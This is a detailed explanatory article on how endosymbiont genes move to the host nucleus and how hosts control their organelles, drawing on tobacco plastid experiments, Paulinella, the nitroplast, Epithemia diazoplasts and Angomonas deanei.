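In 2003, two teams directly measured the movement of plastid DNA into the nucleus. Both used tobacco, because biologists can routinely insert genes into its plastid DNA and a single plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds. Each team inserted a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, attached to a plant-virus control sequence that switches genes on in the nucleus. The gene should have been inactive in the plastid, so a plant would become resistant only if the gene reached the nucleus.

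As an extra precaution, Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis interrupted the gene with an intron taken from a nuclear gene. An intron is a stretch that the cell has to cut out of a gene's RNA copy before it can make the protein. The team then fertilized ordinary tobacco with pollen from the altered plants. Tobacco inherits its plastids from the mother, so a resistant seedling must have received the gene through the father's nuclear DNA. Among about 250,000 seedlings they found 16 independent, heritable insertions, or roughly one for every 16,000 pollen grains. Many of the inserted pieces were more than 20,000 base pairs long, over an eighth of the plastid genome.

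Stegemann and colleagues looked for transfer in leaves. They put pieces of 20 young leaves on a medium containing kanamycin and grew 12 independent resistant plants from them. They used the number of cells in a tobacco leaf to estimate a rate of one transfer per 5 million cells.

Both figures underestimate how often plastid DNA moves to the nucleus. The experiments could detect a transfer only if it included the whole resistance gene and landed where the gene would be switched on. The leaf estimate also wrongly assumed that every cell could grow into a plant.

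The two rates differ about 300-fold. One possible reason is that tobacco destroys the plastids in its developing pollen, which could release their DNA close to the nucleus. Sheppard and her colleagues tested this by making the cross in both directions. When the altered plant was the father, 13 of 146,000 seedlings were resistant, about one in 11,000. When it was the mother, only one of 273,000 seedlings was resistant. One seedling is too few to estimate the female rate precisely, but the difference between the sexes is clear.

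They also tried a gene that stains a cell blue when the nucleus uses it. This suggested one transfer per 200,000 mature leaf cells, 25 times Stegemann's rate. Part of that gap may be real. But a cell can turn blue even if the plastid DNA has entered the nucleus without joining a chromosome, and a plant can't reliably pass on the DNA unless it is in a chromosome.

*Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair* (Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest measurements. Plastid DNA, like mitochondrial DNA, gets into a chromosome when the cell repairs a break there. The researchers disabled one of the two main repair pathways in tobacco plants and repeated the leaf experiment with more than 20,000 leaf pieces, about a billion cells. Stable transfers became more common, because slower repair leaves breaks open for longer and the remaining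 pathway can still join plastid DNA into them. In pollen, the defects raised the transfer rate 5- to 20-fold.

The same experiment showed that the older leaf figure depends on how long the researchers wait, because resistant plants kept appearing at a steady pace for some 120 days. Stegemann's team had waited 60 days. At a constant pace, their one in 5 million would be about one transfer per 300 million cells per day. The fastest mutant reached one per 35 million.

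Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues call DNA repair a strong suppressor of gene transfer. This describes an effect of repair rather than its purpose, since cells need to mend their chromosomes whether or not plastid DNA is present. Still, the host's machinery evidently keeps much of the plastid DNA that reaches the nucleus out of the chromosomes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the host collects its endosymbiont's genes.

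### What happens to the inserted DNA

Much of the plastid DNA that enters the nucleus is soon lost again. Sheppard and Timmis (2009), in *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, followed nine tobacco plants, each with a different new insertion. When a plant with a stable insertion on one chromosome fertilizes itself, three quarters of its seedlings should be resistant. Four plants gave about that proportion. In another four, the proportion varied between seed capsules, and three of those plants had some capsules with no resistant seedlings. The ninth plant consistently gave about half.

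A plant can also silence a gene without losing it, so Sheppard and Timmis looked for the gene itself and found it missing. In the plants with uneven capsules, the loss seemed to have happened during growth, in the branch that led to the affected seeds. Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues later found fewer resistant seedlings than expected in about a third of the lines they tested, again mostly because the gene had been lost.

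Whole genomes show the same turnover over longer periods. Rice has more than 2,000 fragments of plastid DNA in its nucleus, and most appear to be less than a million years old. In plants generally, DNA from plastids and mitochondria makes up about 0.1 to 1 percent of the nuclear genome. The tree *Moringa oleifera* is an outlier, with 4.7 percent from plastids alone.

Transferred fragments rarely become useful, and nobody knows how often this happens in nature, but researchers have reproduced it in the laboratory. In 2006 Sandra Stegemann and Ralph Bock started with tobacco whose nucleus had received a second resistance gene along with the first. The second gene was inactive in the nucleus because it had plastid control sequences. They selected for plants in which it had become active, and found that deletions had brought it next to the first gene's viral control sequence. In the wild, a plastid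 gene would rarely land so close to such a strong control sequence.

Fragments can also become parts of new genes. In the genomes of humans, *Arabidopsis*, rice and yeast, Noutsos and colleagues found 45 insertions of organelle DNA that now encode pieces of nuclear proteins. Most of these pieces do not resemble any protein the organelle made.

### Why the traffic runs one way

In a population of *N* plants, where each new plant has one pollen parent, a rate of one transfer per 16,000 pollen grains adds roughly *N*/16,000 new copies of a given plastid gene to the population's nuclear DNA in each generation.

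Suppose a new copy is harmless and useless. The population has 2*N* copies of each chromosome, and by luck alone any one of them may become the ancestor of all later copies. The insertion therefore has a chance of 1/(2*N*) of spreading to every plant. The number that do so per generation is

(*N*/16,000) × 1/(2*N*) = 1/32,000

The population size cancels out, so in a plant with one generation a year, about 31 copies of the gene would become permanent every million years. Deletion would reduce that, perhaps by half. If one in a thousand permanent copies (a figure chosen only for illustration) then acquired what it needed to work, the nucleus would gain a working copy about every 32 million years without deletion, or every 64 million if half were lost.

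The best measurement of transfer in the reverse direction comes from yeast mitochondria. Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox found in 1990 that DNA escaped to the nucleus in about 2 of every 100,000 cells per generation, and that movement from nucleus to mitochondrion was at least 100,000 times rarer. Most of the escaped DNA in yeast stays outside the chromosomes, so these numbers don't apply directly to tobacco. But if plastids had a similar imbalance, a single permanent insertion into their genome would take more than 3 billion years.

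As with mitochondria, the imbalance comes from the number of copies. A tobacco leaf cell has many chloroplasts and loses very little if one bursts. But a cell has only one nucleus, and if that bursts, the cell will probably leave no descendants to inherit any DNA that got into a plastid. Plastids also seem to take up foreign DNA poorly. *An exceptional horizontal gene transfer in plastids* (2006) found only two clear cases of genes from other organisms entering plastid genomes, both ancient.

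The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a useful check because it has just one plastid and would normally die if the plastid burst. Researchers gave the alga a similar marker gene, screened several billion cells and found no transfers. Its nucleus also contains few old fragments of plastid DNA.

The calculation leaves out any benefit to the host, though there may well be one. Genes in the nucleus recombine, which protects them from Muller's ratchet, and a cell may need fewer resources to maintain two copies of a gene than thousands. But the common argument that genes escape a high mutation rate by moving to the nucleus does not work for land plants, whose organelle DNA mutates much more slowly than their nuclear DNA. Yet genes are still moving to the nucleus in some lineages, including flowering plants. Sloan and colleagues conclude that Doolittle's ratchet, which requires only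 a steady supply of DNA, remains difficult to reject.

The water fern *Azolla* has carried a cyanobacterium for at least 60 million years, and neither partner survives alone in nature. The bacterium's genome has decayed, yet none of its genes are known to have moved to the fern. Büyüktaş, Lorberg and de Vries (2025), in *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis*, attribute this to the bacterium living in leaf cavities, outside the fern's cells. This suggests that a host needs a ready supply of DNA, which *Azolla* lacks, to acquire even genes that would be useful to it.

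### Before the plastid can lose its copy

When the nucleus and the plastid both have a working copy of a gene, either copy can decay. If the nuclear copy is lost, the plastid can supply another, but the nucleus hardly ever replaces a lost plastid copy.

Before a plant can do without the plastid copy, the nuclear gene, like a transferred mitochondrial gene, needs control sequences and usually a sequence that directs its protein to the right organelle. It must also be active in the right tissues and make enough protein. Plants inherit nuclear and plastid DNA separately, so nearly every plant in the population needs the nuclear gene. Otherwise, a seedling could inherit a broken plastid gene from its mother and no nuclear replacement from either parent, leaving it without a working copy. Finally, the broken version has to displace the intact one among the many plastid genomes in a cell.

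Although this transfer sounds demanding, some genes have moved to the nucleus repeatedly. The gene *infA* encodes a protein that helps plastid ribosomes start making proteins. Millen and colleagues surveyed 309 flowering plants and inferred that the plastid genome had lost *infA* 24 separate times. They compared the nuclear copies in four of these lineages, and each seemed to have arrived independently.

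Another gene, *rps16*, is partway through the process in *Arabidopsis*. The plastids still make RNA from it, but a protein from a gene that was already in the nucleus now does its job, as in the protein-import ratchet. *Reverse genetics in the Arabidopsis chloroplast genome* (2025) reports replacing the plastid copy with a marker gene to see what it still did, and concludes that the copy is a pseudogene, a gene too damaged to make a working protein.

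### The genes that stay

Plastids have kept some of their genes even though their DNA keeps arriving in the nucleus. The biochemist John Allen has proposed that certain genes stay because each organelle needs to control them locally, a hypothesis called co-location for redox regulation. Photosynthesis passes electrons along a chain of proteins in the chloroplast's internal membranes. If one part of the chain runs faster than another, electrons pile up and can cause damage, and the chloroplast quickly needs more of a particular protein. If the gene for that protein is in the chloroplast, that chloroplast can respond alone. If the gene is in the nucleus, the extra protein would go to all the chloroplasts in the cell, including those with no shortage.

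The genes that remain fit this quite well. Many encode the core proteins of the photosynthetic chain, and the genes left in mitochondria encode the corresponding core of respiration, although the two organelles lost their genes independently. In 1999 Thomas Pfannschmidt, Anders Nilsson and Allen also found direct evidence of the control by growing mustard seedlings under light that overdrove one half of the chain or the other. The chloroplasts changed how actively they transcribed the genes for the core proteins, in the direction that would restore the balance. This shows that chloroplasts regulate these genes locally, but not that a plant would fail if the genes moved to the nucleus.

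The main rival hypothesis is that core proteins of this kind are hard to transport. They sit in membranes and have long water-repelling stretches, so they may jam in the import channels, or the cell may treat them as its own membrane proteins and deliver them to the wrong compartment. They might also be toxic in the cytosol. Sloan and colleagues describe a broad comparison of mitochondrial genes by Johnston and Williams in which a protein's water-repellence helped predict whether its gene stayed. The gene's chemical composition also helped predict this, as did the protein's centrality to energy production, which is closer to Allen's idea.

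Neither hypothesis explains every case. Plants import the proteins that gather light for photosynthesis from the cytosol, even though these proteins span the membrane three times. The large subunit of Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, is not a membrane protein, yet its gene has stayed in the plastids of nearly all photosynthetic species. In 2020 Fang-Qing Guo and colleagues gave plants an extra nuclear gene for D1, one of the most water-repelling proteins of the core. The protein entered the chloroplasts and worked there, and the plants withstood heat better. The experiment shows that D1 can be imported, but not that plants can do without the plastid gene, which these plants still had.

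Most parasitic plants that no longer photosynthesize also keep some plastid DNA, probably because a few of its genes help make essential molecules. Those genes vary from case to case, and Sloan and colleagues mention one parasitic alga and one flowering plant that have probably lost all their plastid DNA. The remaining genes seem to have stayed in the plastid for several reasons, some of which may be temporary.

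### Division from inside and outside

Plastids divide using both bacterial and host machinery. The bacterial part is FtsZ, a division protein that animal mitochondria have lost. In plants, the FtsZ genes have moved to the nucleus and duplicated. The cell makes the proteins in the cytosol and imports them into the plastid, where they form a ring against the inner surface of the inner membrane. Other proteins reach through the two membranes and mark the same place on the outside, where a dynamin-related protein from the host assembles into a second ring. The two rings then constrict together.

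The outer ring resembles the one that divides mitochondria. The inner one shows that a host can take control of division without replacing the bacterial equipment, by controlling the supply of FtsZ. When researchers disabled an FtsZ gene in the moss *Physcomitrella*, its cells ended up with one giant chloroplast instead of dozens of small ones.

Plastids also constrain their hosts. If an alga with a single plastid divided before its plastid did, one daughter cell would have none. In 2016, Nobuko Sumiya and colleagues blocked plastid division in the red alga *Cyanidioschyzon merolae* and found that the cell stopped partway through its own division. Normally it proceeds only once the plastid has begun to divide. The host's reproduction has therefore come to depend on the plastid's, even though the nucleus encodes the machinery for both divisions.

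### Algae inside other cells

Several lineages got their plastids by taking in a whole alga, a process called secondary endosymbiosis. The plastids of diatoms and kelps descend from a red alga, and those of *Euglena* from a green one. These plastids have three or four membranes instead of two, and the extra membranes are a trace of the process. Biologists disagree about how many times secondary endosymbiosis happened.

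The engulfed alga was a eukaryote that had been the controlling partner in an earlier endosymbiosis, and its nucleus already held most of the genes its plastid needed. These genes had to move again, into the new host's nucleus, and their proteins had to cross the additional membranes. In most of these lineages, the alga's nucleus, mitochondria and cytosol have disappeared, leaving little more than the plastid.

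Some of the new hosts later lost photosynthesis but still needed the plastid. The plastid in *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria, descends from a red alga and makes precursors for essential molecules. Parasites growing in blood cells in the laboratory can survive without it if researchers supply one such precursor.

Cryptophytes and chlorarachniophytes still have a remnant of the engulfed alga's nucleus, called a nucleomorph. It has only a few hundred genes, most of them needed to maintain the nucleomorph itself. In 2012, Bruce Curtis, John Archibald and colleagues sequenced the main nuclear genome of one species from each group to find out why the remnant had survived. They found recent insertions of mitochondrial DNA in both genomes, but none from the plastid or the nucleomorph. Each cell has just one plastid and one nucleomorph, so it would be unlikely to leave descendants if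 either one burst. The remaining genes probably can't move to the main nucleus because the cell has no spare plastid or nucleomorph that could burst and release its DNA.

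## Younger organelles: the Paulinella chromatophore, the nitroplast and the diazoplast

Mitochondria and plastids formed so long ago that biologists have to infer the early steps from the finished organelles. Three cyanobacteria moved into eukaryotic cells much more recently. One became the chromatophore, the compartment where the amoeba *Paulinella* photosynthesizes. The other two fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into compounds that cells can use. They are the nitroplast of *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, a single-celled marine alga, and the diazoplast of *Epithemia*, a genus of diatoms (algae with glassy cell walls).

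Sørensen and colleagues review all three cases, and most of the figures in this table come from them.

| | Chromatophore | Nitroplast | Diazoplast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in millions of years | 90–140 | about 91 | 12–35 |
| Number per host cell | 2 | 1 | 2–16 |
| Genome size in millions of base pairs | about 1 | about 1.4 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Abilities or genes lost | about two thirds of its genes | photosynthesis and carbon fixation, among others | photosynthesis, among others |
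| Host proteins detected in it | hundreds | more than 350 | 6, perhaps only at its surface |
| Working genes moved to the nucleus | about 60 | none found | none found |

Even the smallest of these genomes is at least five times the size of a typical plastid genome.

### An amoeba that photosynthesizes

The amoeba *Paulinella* lives on dead leaves in shallow water, inside a shell of silica scales. Its chromatophore descends from a relative of *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus*, two cyanobacteria abundant in the sea. It still looks much like a cyanobacterium, although it has about 140 times the volume of its free-living relatives. When the amoeba divides, one of its two chromatophores goes to the daughter cell.

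Lhee, Lee and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Amoeba Genome Reveals Dominant Host Contribution to Plastid Endosymbiosis* that the chromatophore's ancestor had about 2,500 gene families. Fewer than 900 genes remain. The lost genes include those for DNA polymerase I and DNA ligase, enzymes that bacteria use to copy and repair their DNA. The amoeba's nucleus encodes versions of both, so the chromatophore probably can't copy its DNA without the host.

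In 2012 Eva Nowack and Arthur Grossman showed that host-made proteins reach the chromatophore. They studied PsaE and PsaK, two small parts of photosystem I, one of the protein assemblies that capture light. The genes for both had moved from the chromatophore to the nucleus. They gave the cells radioactive amino acids to mark newly made proteins, and added drugs that blocked either the host's ribosomes or the chromatophore's bacterial ones. They found that the host's ribosomes made PsaE and PsaK, and that both proteins were part of photosystem I inside the chromatophore.

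The same experiments suggest that PsaE reaches the chromatophore through the Golgi apparatus, where eukaryotic cells sort proteins for export and for delivery to other compartments. Antibodies carrying gold particles attached to PsaE both in the Golgi and on the chromatophore's internal membranes. *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle* points out that a similar route exists in several algae that got their plastids by taking in another alga. The amoeba apparently brings proteins to its chromatophore with a transport system it already had for other purposes.

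Singer, Poschmann and colleagues (2017), in *Massive protein import into the early-evolutionary-stage photosynthetic organelle*, then searched for imported proteins in general. They used mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins by weighing their fragments and matching the weights to known gene sequences, and found hundreds of nuclear-encoded proteins in the chromatophore.

The imported proteins fall into two groups. Those longer than about 250 amino acids (the units that make up a protein) start with a targeting sequence of roughly 200 amino acids, which directs them to the chromatophore. The first 50 or so contain sorting signals for the Golgi route, and the cell usually cuts them off during import. The rest stays on the protein and may help it through the chromatophore's inner membrane. Proteins shorter than 90 amino acids have no obvious targeting sequence, and nobody knows exactly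 how they get in. Some of them kill the bacterium *E. coli* at high concentrations in the laboratory, but Sørensen and colleagues think this probably reflects an ability to cross membranes rather than the proteins' normal function.

Many of the imported proteins would give a host control over its organelle. They include the enzymes for copying DNA, a family of more than 200 short proteins that bind to DNA, and about 20 longer proteins of a type that regulates chloroplast genes in green algae.

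### Where the imported proteins came from

Most of these proteins do not come from the chromatophore's ancestor. Lhee and colleagues sequenced the nuclear genome of *Paulinella micropora* and searched its 32,361 predicted genes for the long address label, using labels from known chromatophore proteins in a related species as a template. They found 291 proteins with the label, of which only 11 clearly came from the chromatophore's ancestor and 7 from other bacteria. The other 273, or 94 percent of the total, were either host proteins or proteins of unidentified origin.

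The true share from the chromatophore's ancestor may be higher than the 4 percent that these numbers give. Many *Paulinella* proteins resemble nothing in the databases. They may be new, or they may have changed beyond recognition, and a few could be cyanobacterial. The search also covered only long proteins, while several genes that came from the chromatophore, including those for PsaE and PsaK, encode short ones.

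It is unlikely to be high enough to change the conclusion. Singer and colleagues had measured proteins directly in another species, *P. chromatophora*, and also found that host proteins dominated. Nowack, who led that work, said in a release from her university, HHU Düsseldorf, titled *Photosynthesis originates from undigested bacteria*, that a smaller part came from other bacteria that the amoeba's ancestors fed on. Across the whole nucleus of *P. micropora*, Lhee and colleagues counted 50 acquisitions of genes from the chromatophore and 98 from other bacteria.

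Human mitochondria have a similar mixture, with only about 15 percent of their proteins traceable to the ancestral bacterium. The host's proteins might have taken a billion years to displace the bacterium's there, but in *Paulinella* host proteins already dominate among the imported proteins after little more than a hundred million years.

The amoeba's import of proteins also seems to have kept expanding. The two *Paulinella* species, which separated about 60 million years ago, share 208 of the long imported proteins, and Lhee and colleagues infer that *P. micropora* added its other 83 after the split. The amoeba has adjusted less in other respects. On average, about half the genes of a single-celled alga are more active at certain times of day, as one might expect in an organism that lives on light, but only 4 percent of *P. micropora*'s genes are.

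### A compartment with no transferred genes

For years, oceanographers knew the nitroplast only as UCYN-A, a cyanobacterium whose nitrogen-fixing gene kept appearing in seawater samples. Hagino, Onuma and colleagues identified it as a small round body inside the alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* (*Discovery of an Endosymbiotic Nitrogen-Fixing Cyanobacterium UCYN-A in Braarudosphaera bigelowii (Prymnesiophyceae)*, 2013). It has kept all its genes for fixing nitrogen but cannot photosynthesize. Isotope tracing shows that nitrogen compounds pass quickly from UCYN-A to the alga, and carbon compounds the other way.

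In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), Tyler Coale and colleagues argued that UCYN-A had become an organelle and named it the nitroplast. Part of their evidence came from imaging dividing cells with soft X-ray tomography, which combines X-ray views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. According to Plantae's *A nitrogen-fixing algal organelle*, the images showed the single nitroplast dividing alongside the cell's other compartments, with one copy going to each daughter cell.

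Proteins are better evidence than coordinated division of which partner sets the timing, because either partner could be coordinating the division. Coale and colleagues isolated nitroplasts and, using mass spectrometry, found more than 350 proteins encoded in the alga's nucleus. According to *The nitroplast revealed a nitrogen fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), some of these are essential for controlling the cell cycle, the sequence of steps by which a cell grows and divides. Others complete chemical pathways in which UCYN-A has lost a step. One is an enzyme that bacteria need to start making proteins. UCYN-A no longer has a gene for it, so the alga probably controls whether the nitroplast can make any proteins.

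Isolated compartments often carry contamination from the rest of the cell, so some of the 350 proteins may not belong in the nitroplast. But 62 percent of them have an unusual extension containing the same short patterns of amino acids, which random contaminants would be unlikely to share. The extension is probably a signal that directs proteins to the nitroplast. Mass spectrometry found no fragments of it, which suggests that the cell cuts it off on arrival. Unlike the signals for mitochondria and chromatophores, it is at the end of the protein. Ribosomes make that end last, so these proteins may already have folded before the cell can recognize the signal. *Braarudosphaera* and *Paulinella* therefore seem to have evolved quite different ways of importing proteins.

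Researchers have found no gene in the alga's nucleus that came from UCYN-A, so the imported proteins that replace UCYN-A's lost ones must have come from the alga's existing genes or from other bacteria.

UCYN-A depends on the alga more than the alga depends on it. *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* reports that nobody has managed to grow UCYN-A on its own. But the alga can lose its nitroplast and live without it in culture when researchers supply nitrogen compounds. It may seldom be able to do so in the open ocean, where such compounds are scarce.

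### DNA that arrives and does nothing

The diazoplast comes from the same group of free-living cyanobacteria as the nitroplast, but it joined its host separately and much later. Its host, a diatom, already had plastids, so it could supply the products of photosynthesis while the cyanobacterium specialized in fixing nitrogen. *Epithemia* diatoms pass on their diazoplasts in both asexual and sexual reproduction.

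Frail, Steele-Ogus and colleagues (2025), in *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis*, compared the nuclear genomes of two species that diverged early in the history of the partnership. They found broken and rearranged pieces of diazoplast DNA in the nucleus of the freshwater species *E. clementina*, but none of the pieces contained a working gene. They found no diazoplast DNA in the nucleus of the marine species *E. pelagica*.

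So DNA can move from an endosymbiont to the nucleus, as plastid DNA does in tobacco, without taking over any of the endosymbiont's functions. The diazoplast still relies on its own genes and whatever nutrients the diatom provides.

Frail and colleagues detected only six host proteins in the diazoplasts of *E. clementina*. One resembles enzymes that attach ubiquitin, the protein that marks damaged mitochondria for destruction, but the function of all six is unknown. The host membrane around the diazoplasts comes off when researchers isolate them, so the proteins must have crossed that membrane, though they may have stopped at the bacterium's surface.

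The survey may have missed some imported proteins, especially rare ones, because it detected only 6.5 percent of the proteins predicted from the diatom's nuclear genes. But it detected about as large a share of the endosymbiont's own proteins as the surveys of the chromatophore and the nitroplast did, so Sørensen and colleagues think the difference between six imported proteins and several hundred is real.

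A diatom may be able to influence its diazoplasts without sending in many proteins. *Metabolic commitment and nitrogen control of diazotrophy* reports that when researchers gave *Epithemia adnata* ammonium, a ready-made nitrogen compound, the levels of many diazoplast proteins fell. The experiment does not show how the ammonium lowered them, but a host that regulated the supply of such a nutrient would have some control over its endosymbiont.

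### Import before gene transfer

The nitroplast is strong evidence that a host has other sources of control over an endosymbiont besides the movement of its genes to the nucleus, which biologists long regarded as a major one. The alga supplies hundreds of proteins, some of them essential to the nitroplast, although no gene is known to have moved from UCYN-A to the alga's nucleus. The host needs a protein that can do the job and a way to deliver it. The gene for that protein may always have been the host's own, or it may have come from an unrelated bacterium.

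Sørensen and colleagues conclude that genetic integration does not require gene transfer. They think gene transfer played a minor part in *Paulinella*. They expect it to matter more when imported proteins replace many of the endosymbiont's genes, when the host has few other sources of suitable genes, and when large pieces of the endosymbiont's DNA often reach the host's chromosomes.

The number of endosymbionts in a cell may affect gene transfer, as it seems to for plastids, since a cell can survive losing one only if it has others. *B. bigelowii* has a single nitroplast and no known transferred genes, whereas *Paulinella* has two chromatophores and *Epithemia* at least two diazoplasts. But the lack of transferred DNA in *E. pelagica* doesn't fit neatly, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

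Büyüktaş and colleagues suggest that the number of transferred genes may also be small because these partnerships haven't lasted long enough for many to accumulate. They may well be right. If so, gene transfer would add to control that the host already had, at least in the chromatophore and the nitroplast.

It is less clear what started the import. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that the host gained control first and the endosymbiont lost genes later. The review *Paulinella chromatophora – rethinking the transition from endosymbiont to organelle* also places import early. In 2022 Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya proposed that the endosymbiont's loss of key genes may itself have helped the *Paulinella* host gain control early on. An endosymbiont could survive such a loss for a while if nutrients from the host made up for it.

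The evidence from *Paulinella* is not enough to decide between these. Among the 208 shared proteins, the largest identified group handles genetic information, which Lhee and colleagues take as a sign of early host control. But the two species' common ancestor lived about 60 million years ago, and by the same study's dates the partnership was already more than 60 million years old by then. The shared proteins could have arrived at any time in that period, before or after the genes they replace were lost. The diazoplast is younger than the nitroplast, but it is not necessarily an early version of it. It may be evolving along a different course, as Frail and colleagues' title implies.

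### Which of them are organelles

*The Symbiosome* recounts that biologists once disagreed about whether the chromatophore was an organelle. The chromatophore now meets even the strict 1985 test, because it imports the proteins PsaE and PsaK, whose genes have moved to the host's nucleus.

The nitroplast fails that test. Berkeley Lab (2024) instead bases the case for calling it an organelle on coordinated division and dependence on host proteins. Karnkowska and colleagues accept it as a "bona fide organelle", while Büyüktaş and colleagues call it "organelle-like". *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* notes that the evidence comes from only one of up to eight proposed sublineages, UCYN-A2. The others may be equally integrated, but that needs checking.

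The chromatophore and the nitroplast qualify as organelles if an organelle must rely on many host proteins and reproduce only with its host. On present evidence, the diazoplast does not meet that definition. Frail and colleagues describe it as an obligate endosymbiont that has persisted while its hosts split into new species over millions of years. It seems to have lost its independence even though few host proteins, if any, have taken over its functions.

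## Angomonas deanei: a host that controls when its bacterium divides

*Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled parasite of insects, sends only a handful of known proteins to the bacterium inside it, but the bacterium cannot divide properly without some of them. Biologists know this because they can alter the parasite's genes to remove one host protein at a time and see what happens to the bacterium. Maurya (2025) notes in *Unraveling host-derived molecular mechanisms for interacting with a bacterial endosymbiont* that they cannot yet alter the genes of *Paulinella* or *Braarudosphaera*.

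### One bacterium in each cell

*A. deanei* lives in the guts of mosquitoes, blowflies and other insects. It belongs to the trypanosomatids, the family that includes the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and Chagas disease. Every member of its subfamily carries a single bacterium, descended from one that their common ancestor took in about 40 to 120 million years ago, according to *How an organelle evolves* (2025). The bacterium lies directly in the host's cytosol. Its genome has shrunk to 0.8 million base pairs, smaller than the chromatophore's.

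The bacterium supplies its host with several amino acids and with heme, an iron-containing molecule that many proteins need. In return, the host gives it energy-rich compounds and proline, an amino acid the bacterium can no longer make.

How much the host needs the bacterium depends on the strain. In 1977 Mundim and Roitman used the antibiotic chloramphenicol to rid one strain of its bacterium, and that strain still grows in a rich medium. Every attempt to do the same with the strain that most laboratories now study has failed, and cells that lose the bacterium die. The bacterium-free strain is a valuable control, because it should be able to do without any host protein that matters only for the bacterium.

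Each daughter cell receives exactly one bacterium. *The Bacterium Endosymbiont of Crithidia deanei Undergoes Coordinated Division with the Host*, which uses the parasite's older name, worked out the order of division from light and electron microscope images. The bacterium divides first, followed by the structure at the base of the flagellum and the cell's mitochondrial DNA, then the nucleus, and finally the cell. As with the nitroplast, this regularity does not show which partner controls the timing.

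### What the bacterium can no longer do

In most bacteria, the FtsZ ring is only one part of the division machinery. Other proteins anchor the ring to the membrane, and still others build a new wall across the cell and then split it.

The bacterium in *A. deanei* still has the gene for FtsZ. But *Predicting the Proteins of Angomonas deanei, Strigomonas culicis and Their Respective Endosymbionts* found no genes for ZipA and FtsA, which normally anchor the FtsZ ring, or for FtsE, which interacts with FtsZ. Maurya, Kröninger and colleagues (2025), in *A nucleus-encoded dynamin-like protein controls endosymbiont division in the trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, compared genomes across the whole subfamily and concluded that none of these bacteria can build the dividing wall unaided. The bacterium can probably still mark where it should divide, since it seems to have kept the proteins that position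 FtsZ.

### Host proteins at the division site

In 2023 Morales, Ehret and colleagues looked for host proteins that might make up for these losses. They used mass spectrometry to find proteins encoded in the host's nucleus that were more abundant in isolated bacteria than in whole cells. To rule out contaminants, they attached fluorescent labels to the candidates and checked where they went in living parasites. Seven went to the bacterium. The team called these endosymbiont-targeted proteins, or ETPs, and numbered them.

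Three of the seven, ETP2, ETP7 and ETP9, gathered in a ring around the place where the bacterium divides. Technology Networks' *Study shows how cells gain control over their bacterial symbionts* explains that the researchers could guess the functions of two of them from their sequences. ETP9 resembles the dynamins that divide mitochondria and plastids, and ETP7 resembles enzymes that cut bacterial cell walls. ETP9 probably began as a spare copy of the dynamin that divides the parasite's mitochondrion.

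Seven host proteins are few compared with the hundreds in the chromatophore and the nitroplast, so Sørensen and colleagues rate this bacterium as less genetically integrated than either. But ETP9 acts from outside the bacterium, so the host could gain some control over the bacterium's division without a way to get proteins through its membranes. Two other proteins, ETP3 and ETP8, do seem to end up inside the bacterium, but nobody has established how they get in.

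### Removing ETP9

A protein's location suggests what it does but doesn't prove it. The obvious test was to delete both copies of the ETP9 gene, but the researchers never obtained a living parasite without them. Instead, they used morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that stick to the RNA copy of a chosen gene and stop ribosomes from making protein from it. This temporary reduction in the protein is called a knockdown.

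When ETP9 was depleted, the bacteria kept growing but could not divide properly, so they became long threads. FtsZ formed rings at several points along each thread, so the bacterium's own part of the machinery was still marking division sites. The bacterium-free strain did not need ETP9, which is good evidence that the protein's essential job concerns the bacterium. However, that strain descends from a different parent strain and may differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect.

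Host cells containing threads also became badly misshapen. In similar experiments with ETP2, the misshapen cells had several flagella and several clusters of mitochondrial DNA but usually only one nucleus, which was enlarged. The host had apparently gone on copying its DNA without dividing. In this strain, then, the bacterium needs a host protein to divide, and its failure to divide disrupts the host's own division.

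### How ETP9 finds its place

ETP9 reaches the division site after FtsZ has formed its ring there. In *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, Maurya, Cadena and colleagues (2025) tested whether ETP2, which arrives earlier, brings ETP9 there.

They replaced one copy of the ETP2 gene without any visible effect. Several attempts to replace the second copy failed. When they tried to disrupt it instead, only one of 15 clones had the change they wanted, and it may still make a shortened ETP2 protein of 245 amino acids. They examined 425 cells of this clone:

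| Condition of the cell | Share |
|---|---|
| One bacterium of normal shape | 45% |
| Thread-like bacterium in a misshapen host | 32% |
| No bacterium | 20% |
| Two nearly separated daughter cells, still joined by an undivided bacterium | 3% |

The clone also grew more slowly than normal parasites. Knocking down ETP2 with morpholinos produced the same threads within 24 hours, so an accident in the one clone is unlikely to have caused them. In the bacterium-free strain, cells without ETP2 looked normal. But the knockdown slightly slowed that strain's growth, perhaps because the morpholino also affected another gene. The researchers could not check this with a second morpholino because the ETP2 gene had no other suitable binding site.

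The team then knocked down each protein and checked where the others went. Without ETP2, FtsZ still formed its rings, but ETP9 formed scattered spots instead of a ring. Without ETP9, ETP2 still formed rings along the threads. ETP9 therefore depends on ETP2 for its position, while nobody has identified how ETP2 finds the site. The 45 percent of cells that looked normal suggest that ETP9 sometimes reaches the site anyway, either with help from the shortened ETP2 or by attaching to the bacterium on its own.

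Related parasites may do this differently. *Kentomonas*, another member of the subfamily, has no recognizable ETP2, and its version of ETP9 has changed so much that it may not work as a dynamin.

The bacterium does not have to wait for the host cell to split before it divides. To check that their method worked, the researchers also knocked down tubulin, a protein that the host needs for its own division. The host cells failed to divide, but clumps of bacteria built up inside some of them, and these bacteria had separated from each other normally. The bacterium may respond to an earlier stage of the host's cycle, since the stalled cells kept accumulating compartments that contained DNA.

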